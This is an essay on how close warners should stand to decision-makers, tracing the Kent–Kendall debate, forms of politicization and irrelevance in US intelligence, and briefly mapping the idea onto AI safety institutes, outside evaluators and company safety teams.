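# How close warners should be to decision-makers: intelligence analysts and policymakers, AI evaluators, governments and executives

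## What a warning is and who gives it to whom

A warning is a judgment that serious harm may be coming, delivered to someone who can act on it. The warner forms the judgment and may be an intelligence analyst, an epidemiologist or a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The decision-maker has the power to act and may be a minister, a commander, a chief executive or a board. American intelligence officials and scholars have argued about how close the two should be since 1949, when Sherman Kent published the book that set the profession's doctrine and Willmoore Kendall criticized it in a review.

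People who debate how close warners should be to decision-makers fear two failures. Politicization means shaping an assessment, or its use, to fit what someone wants rather than what the evidence shows. Irrelevance means that an assessment, even a sound one, plays no part in any decision. Pillar's *The Perils of Politicization*, which draws on his 28 years at the CIA, gives the usual view that moving closer to decision-makers makes warners more relevant but less objective. This view is hard to test as stated because politicization, irrelevance and especially distance each cover several things that need not occur together.

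### From evidence to action

A warning involves five steps. The warner gathers evidence, forms a judgment and delivers it, and the decision-maker then decides how to respond and may or may not act. The relationship between them matters long before and after the briefing.

Who chooses the questions affects the evidence. The official US account of the intelligence process starts with policymakers setting priorities. In practice they rarely give guidance, according to *Intelligence and Policymaking* (Gomez, 2023), a study by a former intelligence official for the think tank fp21. Analysts and their managers pick topics themselves, and many reports are produced without anyone knowing whom they are for. A policymaker who asks too eagerly causes a different problem. Before the Iraq war, the Bush administration repeatedly asked for any link between Saddam Hussein's government and al-Qaida. Pillar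 argues that even scrupulous answers to such requests add up to a lopsided file, and that the official who reads it may take its size as a sign of a real link, forgetting that his own interest produced it.

Analysts then have to make a judgment, and few intelligence questions have a yes-or-no answer. They have to say how strong an army is, or how close a government is to a terrorist group, and the evidence usually allows a range of answers. Pillar compares such a judgment to a sliding lever that a slight push can move. The push often comes from ordinary review. Managers who expect trouble over an unwelcome draft question it more closely than they would a welcome one, and analysts learn which drafts get approved.

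The delivery of a warning includes its wording, order, timing and messenger. In 2020, US analysts drafted a memo on threats to that year's election. The chair of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint assessments of the US agencies, rewrote it to open with what the agencies did not know. Analysts felt that he had buried the threat, while he said it was good practice to lay out the gaps. Both accounts appear in a report to the Senate by the ombudsman of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who looks into complaints of bias (ODNI, 2021), and on the face of it either could be right. Meyer, De Franco and Otto, who studied warnings about war, treat a warning as an attempt to persuade. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) reports from that research that the warners who got through tended to have earlier personal contact with the decision-maker,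 a good track record and a similar political outlook.

Davis (2003), a scholar at the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, holds that policymakers are entitled to question and test a judgment because they answer for the action that follows, so sharp questions are no proof of meddling. Policymakers also have to weigh costs that the warner may know nothing about. The action threshold is the probability of harm above which a precaution costs less than the expected loss it prevents. If a precaution costs C and would wholly prevent a loss of L, the threshold is C/L, so spending 1 million to prevent a loss of 50 million makes sense once the probability passes 2 percent. If the precaution would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 4 percent. An analyst who writes "unlikely" and means 5 percent may therefore have made the case for acting without knowing it. The warner supplies the probability,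 and the decision-maker judges the costs and the value of what is at stake.

Decision-makers may fail to act even on a warning they have received and believed. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, reviews the public record on the attacks of 11 September 2001 and concludes that the agencies gave a general warning and that officials received and believed it. Officials did not, however, take protective measures on the scale of the threat. One explanation Davis reports is that they had accepted the danger without reaching that conclusion themselves, and were unwilling to accept the political and economic consequences of acting. His account is favourable to the agencies, and he wrote it for a CIA research centre sixteen months after the attacks, so the claim that they gave a warning deserves some caution. But the gap he describes between belief and action is real, and better access to decision-makers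 would not obviously have closed it.

Acting on one warning also affects how people receive the next. When officials take a precaution and nothing happens, they often cannot tell whether the warning was false or the precaution worked. Meyer notes that when the coronavirus arrived, many people in Britain still remembered accusations of overreaction to the mild swine flu of 2009.

### Strategic and tactical warning

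Tactical warning concerns a particular attack or failure that is imminent in a particular place. Analysts look for the perpetrator, the target, the time and the method. Strategic warning concerns a kind of threat. Before there is any sign of a specific attack or failure, analysts tell officials that the danger is growing and that they should look again at their defences. Davis compares the policymaker who receives strategic warning to a homeowner, who cannot know when a burglar will come but can fit lights, good locks and an alarm.

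A decision-maker can have one kind of warning and lack the other. The most conspicuous case in CIA's *Strategic Warning* (not Davis's paper of the same title) is the Normandy landing of 1944. The Germans fully expected an invasion and potentially had hours of notice that a fleet was on its way, but Allied deception still achieved tactical surprise. Davis infers from the long record of such surprises that no intelligence service can prevent them all. He would judge warning by how much it helps to limit damage, and only secondarily by whether analysts predicted the event.

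Tactical warning needs a fast channel to a decision-maker who will answer. Strategic warning rests on inference, and acting on it means spending money and accepting inconvenience now to guard against something that may never happen. Davis therefore wants policymakers involved from the start, choosing topics and agreeing which indicators to watch, so that they recognise their own thinking in the warning when it arrives. He admits that they might come to dominate the analysis. His remedy, that leaders on both sides tolerate no abuses, is the weakest part of his proposal.

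### Four forms of politicization

Authors disagree about what the word covers. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay by the political scientist Joshua Rovner for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, files cherry-picking under neglect, together with policymakers who ignore intelligence altogether. Pillar counts misleading public use of intelligence as politicization. So does the textbook author Mark Lowenthal count cherry-picking, as Tomes (2015), in *On the Politicization of Intelligence*, reports. The choice of definition can settle a verdict in advance. In 2004 a Senate inquiry found no case in which anyone had pressed analysts to change their reporting on Iraqi weapons, and for some readers that meant there had been no politicization. Senate Democrats replied that it had happened in other ways. The wider definition at least keeps every bending of the evidence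 in view, and it takes in four forms:

- Pressure from above: a superior or a decision-maker demands a different judgment, or simply changes it. In Baghdad in 2005 a general sat down at a junior analyst's laptop and deleted a graph of rising attacks an hour before he was due to speak to the president, as the analyst recalls in Curlee (2026), in *What They Want to Hear*.
- Self-censorship by the warner: nobody asks for anything, and the warner leans towards the welcome answer anyway. In 1962 the US agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably not put nuclear missiles in Cuba, knowing, Pillar writes, that the opposite answer would displease the Kennedy administration.
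- Selective use by the decision-maker: the assessment stays intact, and the decision-maker shows the public only the parts that help. In July 2026, on Curlee's account, the White House released raw reports of Chinese election interference to overrule the agencies' joint finding.
- The warner's own advocacy: the warner bends the work to help or hinder a policy. The ombudsman found in 2020 that analysts working on China seemed reluctant to bring their findings forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies.

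The Cuban example shows how hard it is to establish self-censorship. Davis attributes the same estimate to the analysts not knowing how badly informed Khrushchev was about the seriousness of American warnings. Pillar concedes that self-censorship is generally hard to prove, since nobody can show what an agency would have written under a different government. But he thinks it is far more common than arm-twisting, and he points out that analysts can learn what a president wants from his public speeches. If he is right, moving analysts to another building would do little to prevent it.

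### Four forms of irrelevance

An assessment can arrive too late to inform a decision. According to Davis, a former analyst who had moved to a policy job said her old colleagues did not seem to grasp that policy decisions are delayed for many reasons, but never to wait for an intelligence paper. Gomez blames late assessments on the layers of managerial review, which often cannot keep up with events.

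A warning may also go unread. Davis reports that a senior policymaker complained of warning lists that seemed to exist to meet weekly quotas, and that studies of unlikely but very damaging events had a reputation in some circles as exercises that policymakers largely ignored. Davis wanted more such studies, so he had no motive to exaggerate their unpopularity.

An assessment may also be poorly suited to the decision it is meant to inform. Policy officials told the CIA that it issued periodic warnings with little apparent sense of how wrenching a shift in defensive resources they implied. Meyer complains that too many of the warnings he and his colleagues studied were vague about likelihood, timing and scale. He contrasts them with the Imperial College model of the coronavirus, which he thinks made an impression partly because it showed ministers how deaths might develop under each policy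 they were discussing.

Finally, the decision-maker may read the assessment and discount it. Meyer writes that officials regularly receive competing warnings, usually tied to requests for money, and learn to look for the interest behind each one. Some early coronavirus warnings in Washington apparently carried less weight because officials suspected political bias about China. An article from the US Army War College, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, cites Borer, Twining and Burkett for the claim that US intelligence gave unambiguous warning of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but that leaders did not widely recognise it because they were pursuing other policies. Such lists call for caution because, according to Meyer, the literature tends to overestimate how many real warnings there were and underestimate how hard it is to warn persuasively.

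Politicization can make intelligence irrelevant, because officials who suspect bias stop listening. The FPRI essay adds that a single episode can leave both sides suspicious for years. One product can also be both politicized and irrelevant. The acting director of national intelligence held the 2020 election memo for weeks, with edits that looked politically motivated to the ombudsman. By the time it came out, it no longer matched what the agencies were reporting elsewhere.

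### Five meanings of distance

Gomez traces the standard American model to two rules: policymakers must not steer analysts' conclusions, which is why analysts work in separate organisations, and analysts must not offer policy solutions. People who debate "distance" often mean one of these rules or one of three other things.

| What "distance" refers to | The warner is close if | The warner is far if |
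|---|---|---|
| Place in the organisation | the warner works in the decision-maker's own office or chain of command | the warner works in a separate body with its own head |
| Knowledge of plans | the warner knows which options are open and when the choice falls | the warner learns of plans from the news |
| Control of pay and career | the decision-maker can promote, dismiss or shut out the warner | someone else holds those powers |
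| Control of publication | the decision-maker chooses what comes out, and when | the warner can publish without permission |
| Advice in the product | the assessment recommends a course of action | the assessment states findings only |

Warners who work outside an agency can still depend on it for their careers. In 2020, some of the officers on the National Intelligence Council were on loan from the CIA. When members of the council wrote a memo with a dissenting view of Chinese activity, CIA managers pressed the officers on loan to withdraw their support, and the ombudsman remarked that these people would eventually have to return to their home agency. Having a separate head doesn't protect warners either if someone can dismiss him at will. In 2025, Curlee writes, the director of national intelligence removed the council's acting chair after he refused to "rethink" an assessment of a Venezuelan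 gang.

Knowledge of decision-makers' plans is a different matter, because a warner can know a lot about them without being obliged to anyone. About two decades before Davis wrote, a CIA deputy director complained that his analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. Carmen Medina, who later held the same post, distinguished neutrality, which implies some distance from the client, from integrity, which means giving the fullest answer even when the client will dislike it. She did not think integrity depends on neutrality. Pherson and Pherson repeat her distinction in their textbook.

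The 2007 US estimate of Iran's nuclear programme shows the difference between publishing an assessment and giving advice. One of the officials who prepared it insists, in The American Interest's *It's Complicated* (2013), that the analysts never considered whether it would prevent an attack on Iran, and that decisions about what to do belong to policymakers. Yet the White House ordered the immediate release of an unclassified version of the key judgments, and people on both sides of the argument over military force later claimed that the estimate had "prevented a war". An assessment that contains no advice can still greatly affect policy, and here the analysts did not choose when it was published. They also cannot easily correct a misleading public account. Pillar says that intelligence services have no licence to start a public debate with their own government.

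Warners can evaluate options without recommending one. Davis would let analysts identify and evaluate a government's options but leave recommending and choosing to policymakers. Lowenthal's rule, as Tomes summarizes it, only bars intelligence officers from making policy recommendations, so it could allow them to evaluate options. Meyer, who writes about outside experts as well as officials, goes further and says the best warnings include recommendations that the reader can act on today, ideally with a range of options. He acknowledges that warners can lose credibility by proposing something the government thinks is politically impossible.

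By this measure, the typical American analyst is far from the decision-maker in place and advice but close in career and publication. Anyone who argues that distance did or did not protect that analyst has to specify which kind of distance.

### The three pairs in AI

AI now has three main pairs of warner and decision-maker. A safety institute is a government body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and for weak safeguards. The government decides on laws, security measures and public warnings. An outside evaluator is an organisation independent of an AI company that tests the company's models or practices, and the company decides whether to release, restrict or delay a model. A safety team works inside the company and tests its models and safeguards during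 development and after release, while executives and the board decide on training, release and the team's budget. These pairs only loosely resemble intelligence analysts and policymakers, partly because an AI company owns the systems being tested.

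## The case for keeping warners apart from decision-makers

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian, spent the Second World War in the research branch of the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency. In 1942 his team worked around the clock for several days on the ports and railways of North Africa, which the Allies were about to invade, and the military could hardly believe that so much useful information existed. When the government abolished the agency in 1945, the researchers went to the State Department, where officials were less impressed and diplomats considered themselves the experts on foreign countries. *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis* (Davis, 2002) describes the department's plan to break up the unit and put its analysts under the policy officers of the regional bureaus. Kent resigned as acting director in 1946 and wrote *Strategic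 Intelligence for American World Policy* (1949) to argue for an independent research unit. Even *What If Sherman Kent Was Wrong?* (Brown, 2020) treats his name as almost a synonym for the standard model of relations between intelligence and policy.

### What Kent proposed

Kent saw intelligence as a service. Davis, in *Analysis and Policy*, quotes the central passage of Kent's book, in which analysts keep the people who set objectives, draft policy and run operations well informed, but do not do those jobs themselves. They also point out facts those people may be neglecting and, on request, "analyze alternative courses without indicating choice". An analyst could tell a president what a blockade or an air strike would probably achieve, but would leave the choice to him.

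Kent feared the "slant" or "line" that an office acquires and expects its staff to share more than he feared the influence of official national policy. He thought hard questions were difficult enough without an analyst wondering which answer the boss hoped for. Good management could repair some of the harm done by putting analysts under policy officials, such as when bosses used them as operators or buried them in trivial questions. But Kent thought only a separate organisation could stop analysis from leaning towards the boss's wishes and fears.

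People often remember only that half of the doctrine. In the mid-1980s, CIA analysts taking Davis's course invoked Kent's name to resist a new head of analysis who wanted them to work more closely with officials. Kent's 1949 book gives them little support. He wrote that intelligence "cannot serve if it does not know the doer's mind", and that intelligence which officials ignore is useless, whatever their reason. He conceded that standing too far from policy was a greater danger than standing too close. He rejected a merger because he thought it might destroy intelligence work while curing its distance from policy. Instead, he proposed keeping the two organisations separate and using every known device to make them familiar with each other. He wanted warners to know officials' plans while keeping their distance in where they worked and what they advised.

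### The argument and its weak points

The strongest version of Kent's case draws on his later work as well as the book:

1. An assessment is worth having only if people who dislike its conclusion still believe it.
2. Decision-makers look for support for what they have already begun.
3. Analysts are the junior party, so they are the ones who will bend.
4. An analyst who has advised a course of action gains a stake in its success.

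Analysts should therefore work in their own organisation and make no recommendations.

Officials competing for influence on the president read the same assessments, so all of them need to be able to believe the analysts. Davis argues that a separate unit gives these officials a level playing field. He adds that Congress can trust analysts who do not belong to the administration's policy teams, a benefit to which Kent paid little attention. Congressional distrust can have serious consequences. Curlee and Feinberg (2026), in *Gradually, and Then Suddenly*, write that lawmakers let Section 702, a major surveillance power, expire because they were unwilling to leave it in the hands of the acting director of national intelligence. But they distrusted one official, so the case is weak evidence of how Congress reads analysts' papers. A separate organisation also does not guarantee that people will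 believe its analysts. According to the summary of Betts, in *The Intelligence Community’s Politicization*, partisans on both sides now claim that the agencies are gravely politicized.

The Bush administration's requests about Iraq and al-Qaida fit the claim that decision-makers want support for their policies, but the claim is too strong as a general rule. In lecture notes printed in Davis's *Sherman Kent’s Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, Kent observes that officials also dread ignoring a warning and getting caught unprepared. Often they resist a warning because of the work it would create. Kent reckoned that a minor crisis in a small country might set a hundred officers to meeting, writing and clearing cables. An official who dismisses a warning for that reason is not defending a policy, and moving the analysts further away will not change his mind. Separation also cannot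 stop an official who is determined to find support, because intelligence collectors circulate raw reports before analysts have evaluated them, and officials can interpret these as amateur analysts.

There is better evidence that analysts have less power than policymakers. The State Department could scatter Kent's unit, and the unit could not stop it. More recently, *'Little lily pads'*, a news agency report in The Straits Times, cited three current and former officials who said some analysts avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views for fear of retaliation. But many of those analysts already work in separate agencies. Kent's remedy protects an analyst from an assistant secretary down the corridor much better than from a president who can revoke the analyst's security clearance.

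Kent told a colleague that analysts who went "downtown" to the policy offices to give advice would become advocates and "begin to serve power rather than truth". Someone who recommended an intervention would plausibly read the first reports of its progress too kindly. But Kent's remark is a prediction, and there is also some experience against it. The CIA has long lent analysts to policy offices for a year or two to do the office's normal work. In *Analysis and Policy*, Davis reports that a growing number of veterans thought analysts could take short policy roles and keep their professional identity. He does not compare the analysts' judgments before and after, so this is opinion too.

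### What Kent kept and what he changed

Kent joined the CIA in 1950 and from 1952 to 1967 ran the office that wrote the agencies' joint estimates. He came to stress analysts' independence more and guidance from policymakers less. In a 1965 essay he imagined analysts wishing to know everything, to be believed, and to influence policy for the good. He warned that analysts who put influence first might come to look like an unwanted extra voice on policy, and suggested that influence might follow if they pursued knowledge and credibility instead. The essay was his last published statement on relations between analysts and policymakers, and Davis notes that it does not mention seeking guidance.

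Davis, who had worked under Kent, found a more complicated view in Kent's pencilled notes for lectures he gave to analysts between 1971 and 1973. By then, Kent thought analysts and officials were too far apart when the task was warning and too close when it was judging an enemy's intentions.

In Kent's notes, a warning is complete only when the official has heard it, believed it and acted on it, even if only by calling colleagues together to discuss the threat. Kent describes a bad cycle in which analysts, afraid of failing to warn of something important, warn too often. Officials know this, and they also know what analysts have missed, such as the Iraqi coup of 1958 and the Berlin Wall in 1961, so they decide for themselves what deserves attention. An analyst could get an official's attention by claiming more than the evidence supports, but Kent considers this dishonest and imprudent. He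 recommends that analysts avoid overloading officials, that officials avoid becoming too hardened to warnings and, above all, that the two talk more. He leaves out warning of a Soviet attack on the United States because full-time interagency bodies watched for that.

Even a sound estimate of another government's intentions can mislead officials. Analysts may put the odds at three to one in favour of a judgment, but officials soon treat it as certain, and everyone forgets the one-in-four chance of error. This is most dangerous when officials have reached the same judgment independently. Kent's examples included the Soviet move into Egypt in 1955 and the split between Moscow and Beijing, but he thought Cuba was the best case. In the September 1962 estimate, analysts reasoned that Moscow had never stationed offensive strategic weapons outside its borders and would not start where the United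 States had the military advantage. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected otherwise, but he was away when they wrote the estimate and had only intuition to go on. After the discovery of the missiles, Kent asked the president's four leading advisers on the Soviet Union what they had thought, and all four said they had believed the estimate.

If four senior diplomats found the reasoning convincing, an honest mistake is enough to explain the estimate, and the analysts need not have leaned towards the answer the White House wanted, as Pillar suspected they had. However, Kent had run the office that produced the estimate, so he had reason to prefer this explanation.

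The case also shows a limit of his 1949 remedy. The CIA was already a separate agency, and in the early 1960s it moved from central Washington to suburban Virginia. The two sides were both wrong because they shared an assumption, and no organisational structure could have prevented that. Kent doubted that anything could be done. Davis suggests assigning someone to build the best case for McCone's view from the available evidence. That seems worth trying, though Kent believed his analysts had already applied their methods carefully and still got the wrong answer.

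Kent still insisted on independent judgment and reasoned evidence, but he came to think that the same arrangements could leave analysts too far from officials on one question and too close on another. The notes are terse, and Davis had to fill in gaps. Davis had also just proposed that officials help choose the subjects of warning, so he had a motive to emphasize Kent's call for more talk.

### From doctrine to rules

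Congress turned much of this doctrine into law in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the errors over Iraqi weapons. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective and independent of political considerations. ODNI spelled out the details in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which it first issued in 2007 and replaced with *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, no one may distort or shape an assessment to serve a particular audience, agenda or policy viewpoint. Curlee and Feinberg say the directive's ideas differ little from those in Kent's 1949 book.

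The directive also covers the often forgotten half of Kent's doctrine, requiring analysts to keep track of their customers' activities and schedules, explain what their findings imply and address factors that affect opportunities for action. It is less strict about advice than its reputation suggests, since it bars advocacy from shaping an assessment but does not expressly forbid recommendations. ODNI's *Objectivity*, a web page about the standards, does state flatly that the agencies do not make recommendations. The directive also requires an "analysis of alternatives", meaning rival explanations and possible futures. It does not require analysts to compare the policies a president is considering, although Kent would have had them do so on request.

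When a deputy complained that quoting odds made the office look like a bookmaker's, Kent replied that he would rather be a bookie than a poet. The directive also follows Kent in using numbers. It gives each permitted phrase a range, such as 20 to 45 percent for "unlikely" and 1 to 5 percent for "almost no chance". Even a risk described as "almost no chance" can therefore be high enough for an official to act on, and he may miss this if he reads only the phrase.

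Analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to ODNI's analytic ombuds, the post whose holder investigated the 2020 election memo. The ombuds, a senior executive with no other duties in the office, counsels analysts in confidence, arbitrates, makes recommendations and can open inquiries. Analysts from other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first. The directive does not let the ombuds block an assessment or restore one that a superior has changed. The ombuds reports to the deputy director for mission integration, who is part of the leadership that might be applying the pressure.

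The rules formally remain in force, with ODNI having made the ombuds a more independent post in 2022 and reapproved the standards in 2023. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes a wide reshaping of offices and staff since President Trump's return in 2025, with no change to the related laws. In June 2026 the acting director, Bill Pulte, removed the deputy director to whom the ombuds reports. Curlee and Feinberg say Pulte fired the deputy, while former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the deputy was on administrative leave. According to The Daily Beast's *Secret Chaos Inside Trump’s Spy Agency Exposed*, Jay Clayton, director since August, wants to return the office to its "traditional" functions. That alone would not take the ombuds out of the chain of command. Superiors can also use the standards against analysts. The CIA (2026) announced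 that its director had cited them in ordering the retraction or substantive revision of 19 products, and a critic writing for Lawfare saw an ulterior motive in one retraction.

### Ignorance of the choices at hand

The most serious objection to Kent's compromise is that a separate organisation stays separate without anyone's effort, while guidance lapses as soon as people stop seeking it. Kent himself wrote that good relations required constant effort and became less reliable as the issues grew more important, so analysts may know least about the biggest decisions. Analysts who do not know that a president is choosing between two courses cannot compare them for him. Willmoore Kendall made a version of this point in his 1949 review.

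CIA history gives the objection some weight. Under Eisenhower, the National Security Council met regularly and estimates went into the briefing books, so officials had a reason to talk to analysts. The CIA's head of analysis shared a daily drive with the State Department's chief policy planner, an old friend from law school. Kennedy worked less formally, and analysts often missed the moment of decision. In the following years, many came to assume that good work would reach its readers without guidance.

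Kent argued that analysts can learn what officials are deciding through regular meetings and conversation, without working for them. In his view, analysts must do most of the work of arranging this contact because they are the junior partners. Putting analysts under policy officials would also keep them informed, but it would create the one problem he thought could not be fixed. Later practice partly supports him. During the 1980s, CIA analysts wrote many more memos at officials' request and briefed them informally far more often, while the agency remained separate. At least one senior official praised the results.

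This is a good answer about the organisation. It is weaker on how analysts are to get the guidance, because they could not have created Eisenhower's routine or made Kennedy keep it. In the 1960s Kent made matters worse by warning analysts against going downtown, where they would have learned what the choices were.

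## The case for working beside decision-makers

Willmoore Kendall reviewed Kent's book in July 1949, when both men were teaching at Yale. He was a political scientist who had spent much of the war on propaganda and had then run the Latin American branch of the CIA's forerunner. According to Davis's *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*, he had only a year or so of experience with intelligence analysis, and colleagues from that time remembered him as contemptuous and combative. Kent changed nothing of substance in response, and he kept a torn-out copy of the review with a mocking note on it.

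### What Kendall wanted analysts to do

Kendall agreed with Kent that analysts lacked guidance on the great decisions, but thought Kent had failed to face how dangerous this was. He also thought Kent misunderstood what guidance was for.

Kendall thought American intelligence had a "compulsive preoccupation with prediction" that dated from Pearl Harbor. When a revolt broke out in Bogotá in 1948, officials were ashamed that they had not told the secretary of state the day and hour. Kendall objected that they were treating events "as a tape all printed up inside a machine", which analysts had only to read out to the planners. A footnote in his review, *The Function of Intelligence* (1949), contrasts two kinds of prediction. An absolute prediction is that General de Gaulle will come to power six months from today. A contingent prediction names the factors that will determine whether and when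 he does, and explains how outsiders can influence them. Knowing those factors may allow an official to change the outcome instead of only preparing for it. Brown describes contingent prediction as a method for outcomes with several interacting causes, which leaves out Kendall's main point that someone can act on those causes.

This led Kendall to reject the rule that intelligence analysts should study only foreign countries. He complained that their research stopped "at the 3-mile limit", even when the subject they were following extended past it. They never considered American policies other than the current one, because those counted as domestic matters. But an analyst can hardly explain what the United States could influence without considering what it might do.

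Kendall also thought Kent's analysts would end up as research assistants to planners such as George Kennan at the State Department. He wanted them to inform "politically responsible laymen", whose picture of the world shaped the decisions. Davis takes this group to have included leaders of Congress. Later advocates of closeness have mostly wanted analysts near senior officials, so they agree with Kendall about influence but not about whom analysts should inform.

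Kendall took something Kent allowed only on request and made it the analysts' main job. As Davis reads him, Kendall doubted that officials would give any guidance unless analysts first offered them more. His approach handles the problem of lapsing guidance better than Kent's, because it gives officials a reason to talk to analysts. But Davis observes that Kendall's ideal analysts resemble the regional directors who later served on the National Security Council (NSC) staff, and those directors are policy officials with positions to defend.

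### Gates's programme

Robert Gates, the deputy director who complained that CIA analysts understood every government except their own, had worked on the NSC staff in the 1970s and ran the CIA's analysis from 1982 to 1986. Three days after he started running analysis, he told his staff that their recent work had been "flabby", "complacent" and "inadequate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates' Fiery Rebuttal Shows His Darker Side*.

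Gates wanted every assessment, at a minimum, to spell out what its main judgments implied for American policy, and preferably to point to an opportunity or threat facing the officials who would read it. He thought analysts could do this only if they were "down in the trenches with the policymakers" and knew the objectives, the process and the people.

Analysts were slow to change, partly because many preferred the work they had trained for. The agency did create centres for terrorism and drugs, where analysts worked alongside the officers who collected intelligence and ran operations. In 1992, Davis called the overall effort substantial but "by no means" all-out, and noted that analysts still did not commonly identify what the United States could influence. Officials requested more memos and briefings, which suggests that they found the analysts more useful, but we cannot tell from this whether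 their decisions improved. Critics also accused Gates of slanting Soviet analysis to suit his superiors, a charge he contested at his 1991 confirmation hearings.

### What officials said they wanted

In the early 1990s Davis interviewed officials from the first Bush administration about what had and had not worked in their dealings with analysts, and why. Robert Blackwill had handled Europe and the Soviet Union on the NSC staff in 1989 and 1990, often working from seven in the morning until ten at night. In those two years he read none of the agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimates. He explains in Davis's *A Policymaker's Perspective On Intelligence Analysis* that nobody penalised him for this and that the estimates did not help him do his job.

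Blackwill had spent weeks shaping the agenda for the German foreign minister's visit to Washington, so he did not need a memo on why the minister was coming. But he didn't have time to follow German, French and Italian domestic politics, which affected how his counterparts behaved. The CIA's European analysts followed it for him, and when he travelled they worked into the night so that he had a cable each morning. He also asked them in person how a government might respond to an idea the president was considering. He hesitated to put such questions in writing because they might leak.

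Blackwill chose the CIA over the State Department's intelligence bureau partly because he thought the bureau worked for the secretary of state. He could be close to the CIA's analysts partly because they did not belong to a rival department, one benefit of the separation Kent had wanted. He welcomed their advice on tactics for an established policy but "pushed them back" when they recommended policy. He says that closeness made the analysts franker, though an official is badly placed to know what analysts have kept from him.

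In *Intelligence and Policy*, Miller (2018), a 25-year veteran of the State Department's intelligence bureau, thinks the bureau comes nearest to the ideal arrangement. Its analysts work in the same building as the diplomats, attend most of their meetings and hear at once what they think of an assessment, but policymaking and intelligence analysis stay in separate offices. Miller says the bureau has resisted pressure throughout its history, but also that analysts need superiors who will back them. He is vouching for his own office, and he does not discuss a problem suggested by Blackwill's distrust, that analysts who are close to one official may look to another as if they serve that official's interests.

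Paul Wolfowitz, who ran East Asian policy at the State Department from 1982 to 1986, held regular informal meetings of officials, analysts and intelligence collectors. The analysts explained why they would take one course or another, and the officials decided what to recommend to the president. In Davis's *Paul Wolfowitz on Intelligence Policy-Relations*, Wolfowitz credits this arrangement with much of the American success in managing the Philippines' peaceful transition from the Marcos dictatorship. But he adds that the three officials in daily charge agreed on the goal, which was not usually the case in arms control. When officials disagree about goals, each may want the analysts as allies. Wolfowitz had seen this happen too, and wanted assessments to be "tools" for reaching a decision, not "weapons" for winning an argument. He needed the evidence and the analysts' disagreements for that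 more than he needed their conclusions.

### Opportunity analysis

Davis and others gave the name "opportunity analysis" to work that identifies what a government could do about a situation without choosing for it. A think tank, the National Strategy Information Center, drew up a list of what such analysis should cover, which Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, reproduces:

1. openings to advance American interests by diplomatic, military, economic or covert means
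2. the vulnerabilities of foreign leaders, parties and movements
3. factors that the United States can influence
4. the likely results of particular American actions.

Doug MacEachin, who led CIA analysis from 1993 to 1995, compared the analyst to a football scout. The scout's job is to study the opponent's strengths and weaknesses so that the coach can plan the game, not to predict the score.

Davis advises analysts to learn what officials are about to decide, frame the question as the officials would, and then answer it by the usual standards of evidence. A paper could consist of an official's likely questions with the analyst's answers. Analysts should still deliver bad news, but once they know officials have heard it, they should add what the United States could still do, with the costs and benefits. Davis thinks officials will pay more attention to what they can't do if they also hear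 what they can.

Identifying options is hard to separate from choosing one. Deciding what counts as an opportunity requires a goal, and deciding which opportunities to list narrows the choice. An analyst who describes three ways to weaken a foreign leader and no way to negotiate with him has given advice, even without recommending any of them.

Several reviews in 1996 called for closer ties between analysts and policymakers. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, found irrelevance "arguably" a bigger problem than politicization, and a commission chartered by Congress agreed. The reviews were not independent of one another. Two former heads of analysis, one from the CIA and one from the State Department, sat on both the task force and another of the panels. Davis testified to the commission, which endorsed his remark that an analyst in no danger of politicization is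 probably not doing his job. The reviews are good evidence that experienced people thought analysts were too remote, but not that closer analysts gave sounder assessments.

### The policymaker as client

Kerbel and Olcott proposed a more radical change in *Synthesizing with Clients, Not Analyzing for Customers*, published in the CIA's journal in 2010. They argue that officials have little reason to say what they need because they get assessments for free. The agencies count what they produce and rarely know who uses it. Kerbel and Olcott want analysts to stop supplying products to customers and start advising clients.

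The analyst would begin by asking "What do you want to accomplish?" instead of "What do you want to know?" Librarians do something similar when they help readers work out what they are looking for. An official who wanted "democracy" in some country would have to define it clearly enough to tell whether a policy was advancing it. The two would then privately work through possible policies and revise them as events unfolded. Kerbel and Olcott point out that Kent himself, in a 1948 letter to the CIA's director, recommended sending an analyst to NSC staff discussions.

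Kerbel and Olcott want analysts and policymakers to routinely have conversations like one between Secretary of State Madeleine Albright and Thomas Fingar, who worked in her department's intelligence bureau. After he briefed her on a Middle Eastern country, she asked what she should do. He twice declined to say. She replied that she respected his judgment and wanted to know what he thought, without promising to follow his advice. He then suggested a course of action.

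Their adviser, whom they call a "synthesist", would go beyond opportunity analysis by proposing policies and accepting the client's goal as legitimate. He could argue hard about the means and try to talk the client out of a bad goal. If he failed, he could drop the client, as a lawyer can decline a case, but he would not go public.

Lawyers are a poor comparison for analysts, because opposing clients each have their own lawyer, while rival officials usually have to share the same intelligence agencies. Kerbel and Olcott suggest that the separation between analysts and officials matters more to analysts. They cite a former member of the NSC's Afghanistan team who never heard a White House official complain that intelligence had crossed the line, although Blackwill, another official, did more than complain.

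They also expect better warnings, because a synthesist who warned too often would risk his reputation and his relationship with the client, and so would think harder before warning. But a correct warning can strain the relationship as much as a careless one if the client does not want to hear it, so the same incentive could suppress the warnings that matter most.

Kerbel and Olcott report no test of their model. They cite war games that bring analysts and officials together, and two companies that moved into advising clients, IBM from selling mainframes and Jane's from selling defence encyclopedias. Clients who keep paying IBM presumably find its advice useful, but an official may keep an adviser because the adviser agrees with him.

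### One crisis in two formats

Suppose that a foreign army has gone two months without pay and that its officers oppose the president's plan to postpone an election. He will probably announce the postponement in 18 days. The foreign minister of another country has 4,000 citizens there, and commercial flights have about 300 free seats a day. Analysts who keep their distance might write this estimate:

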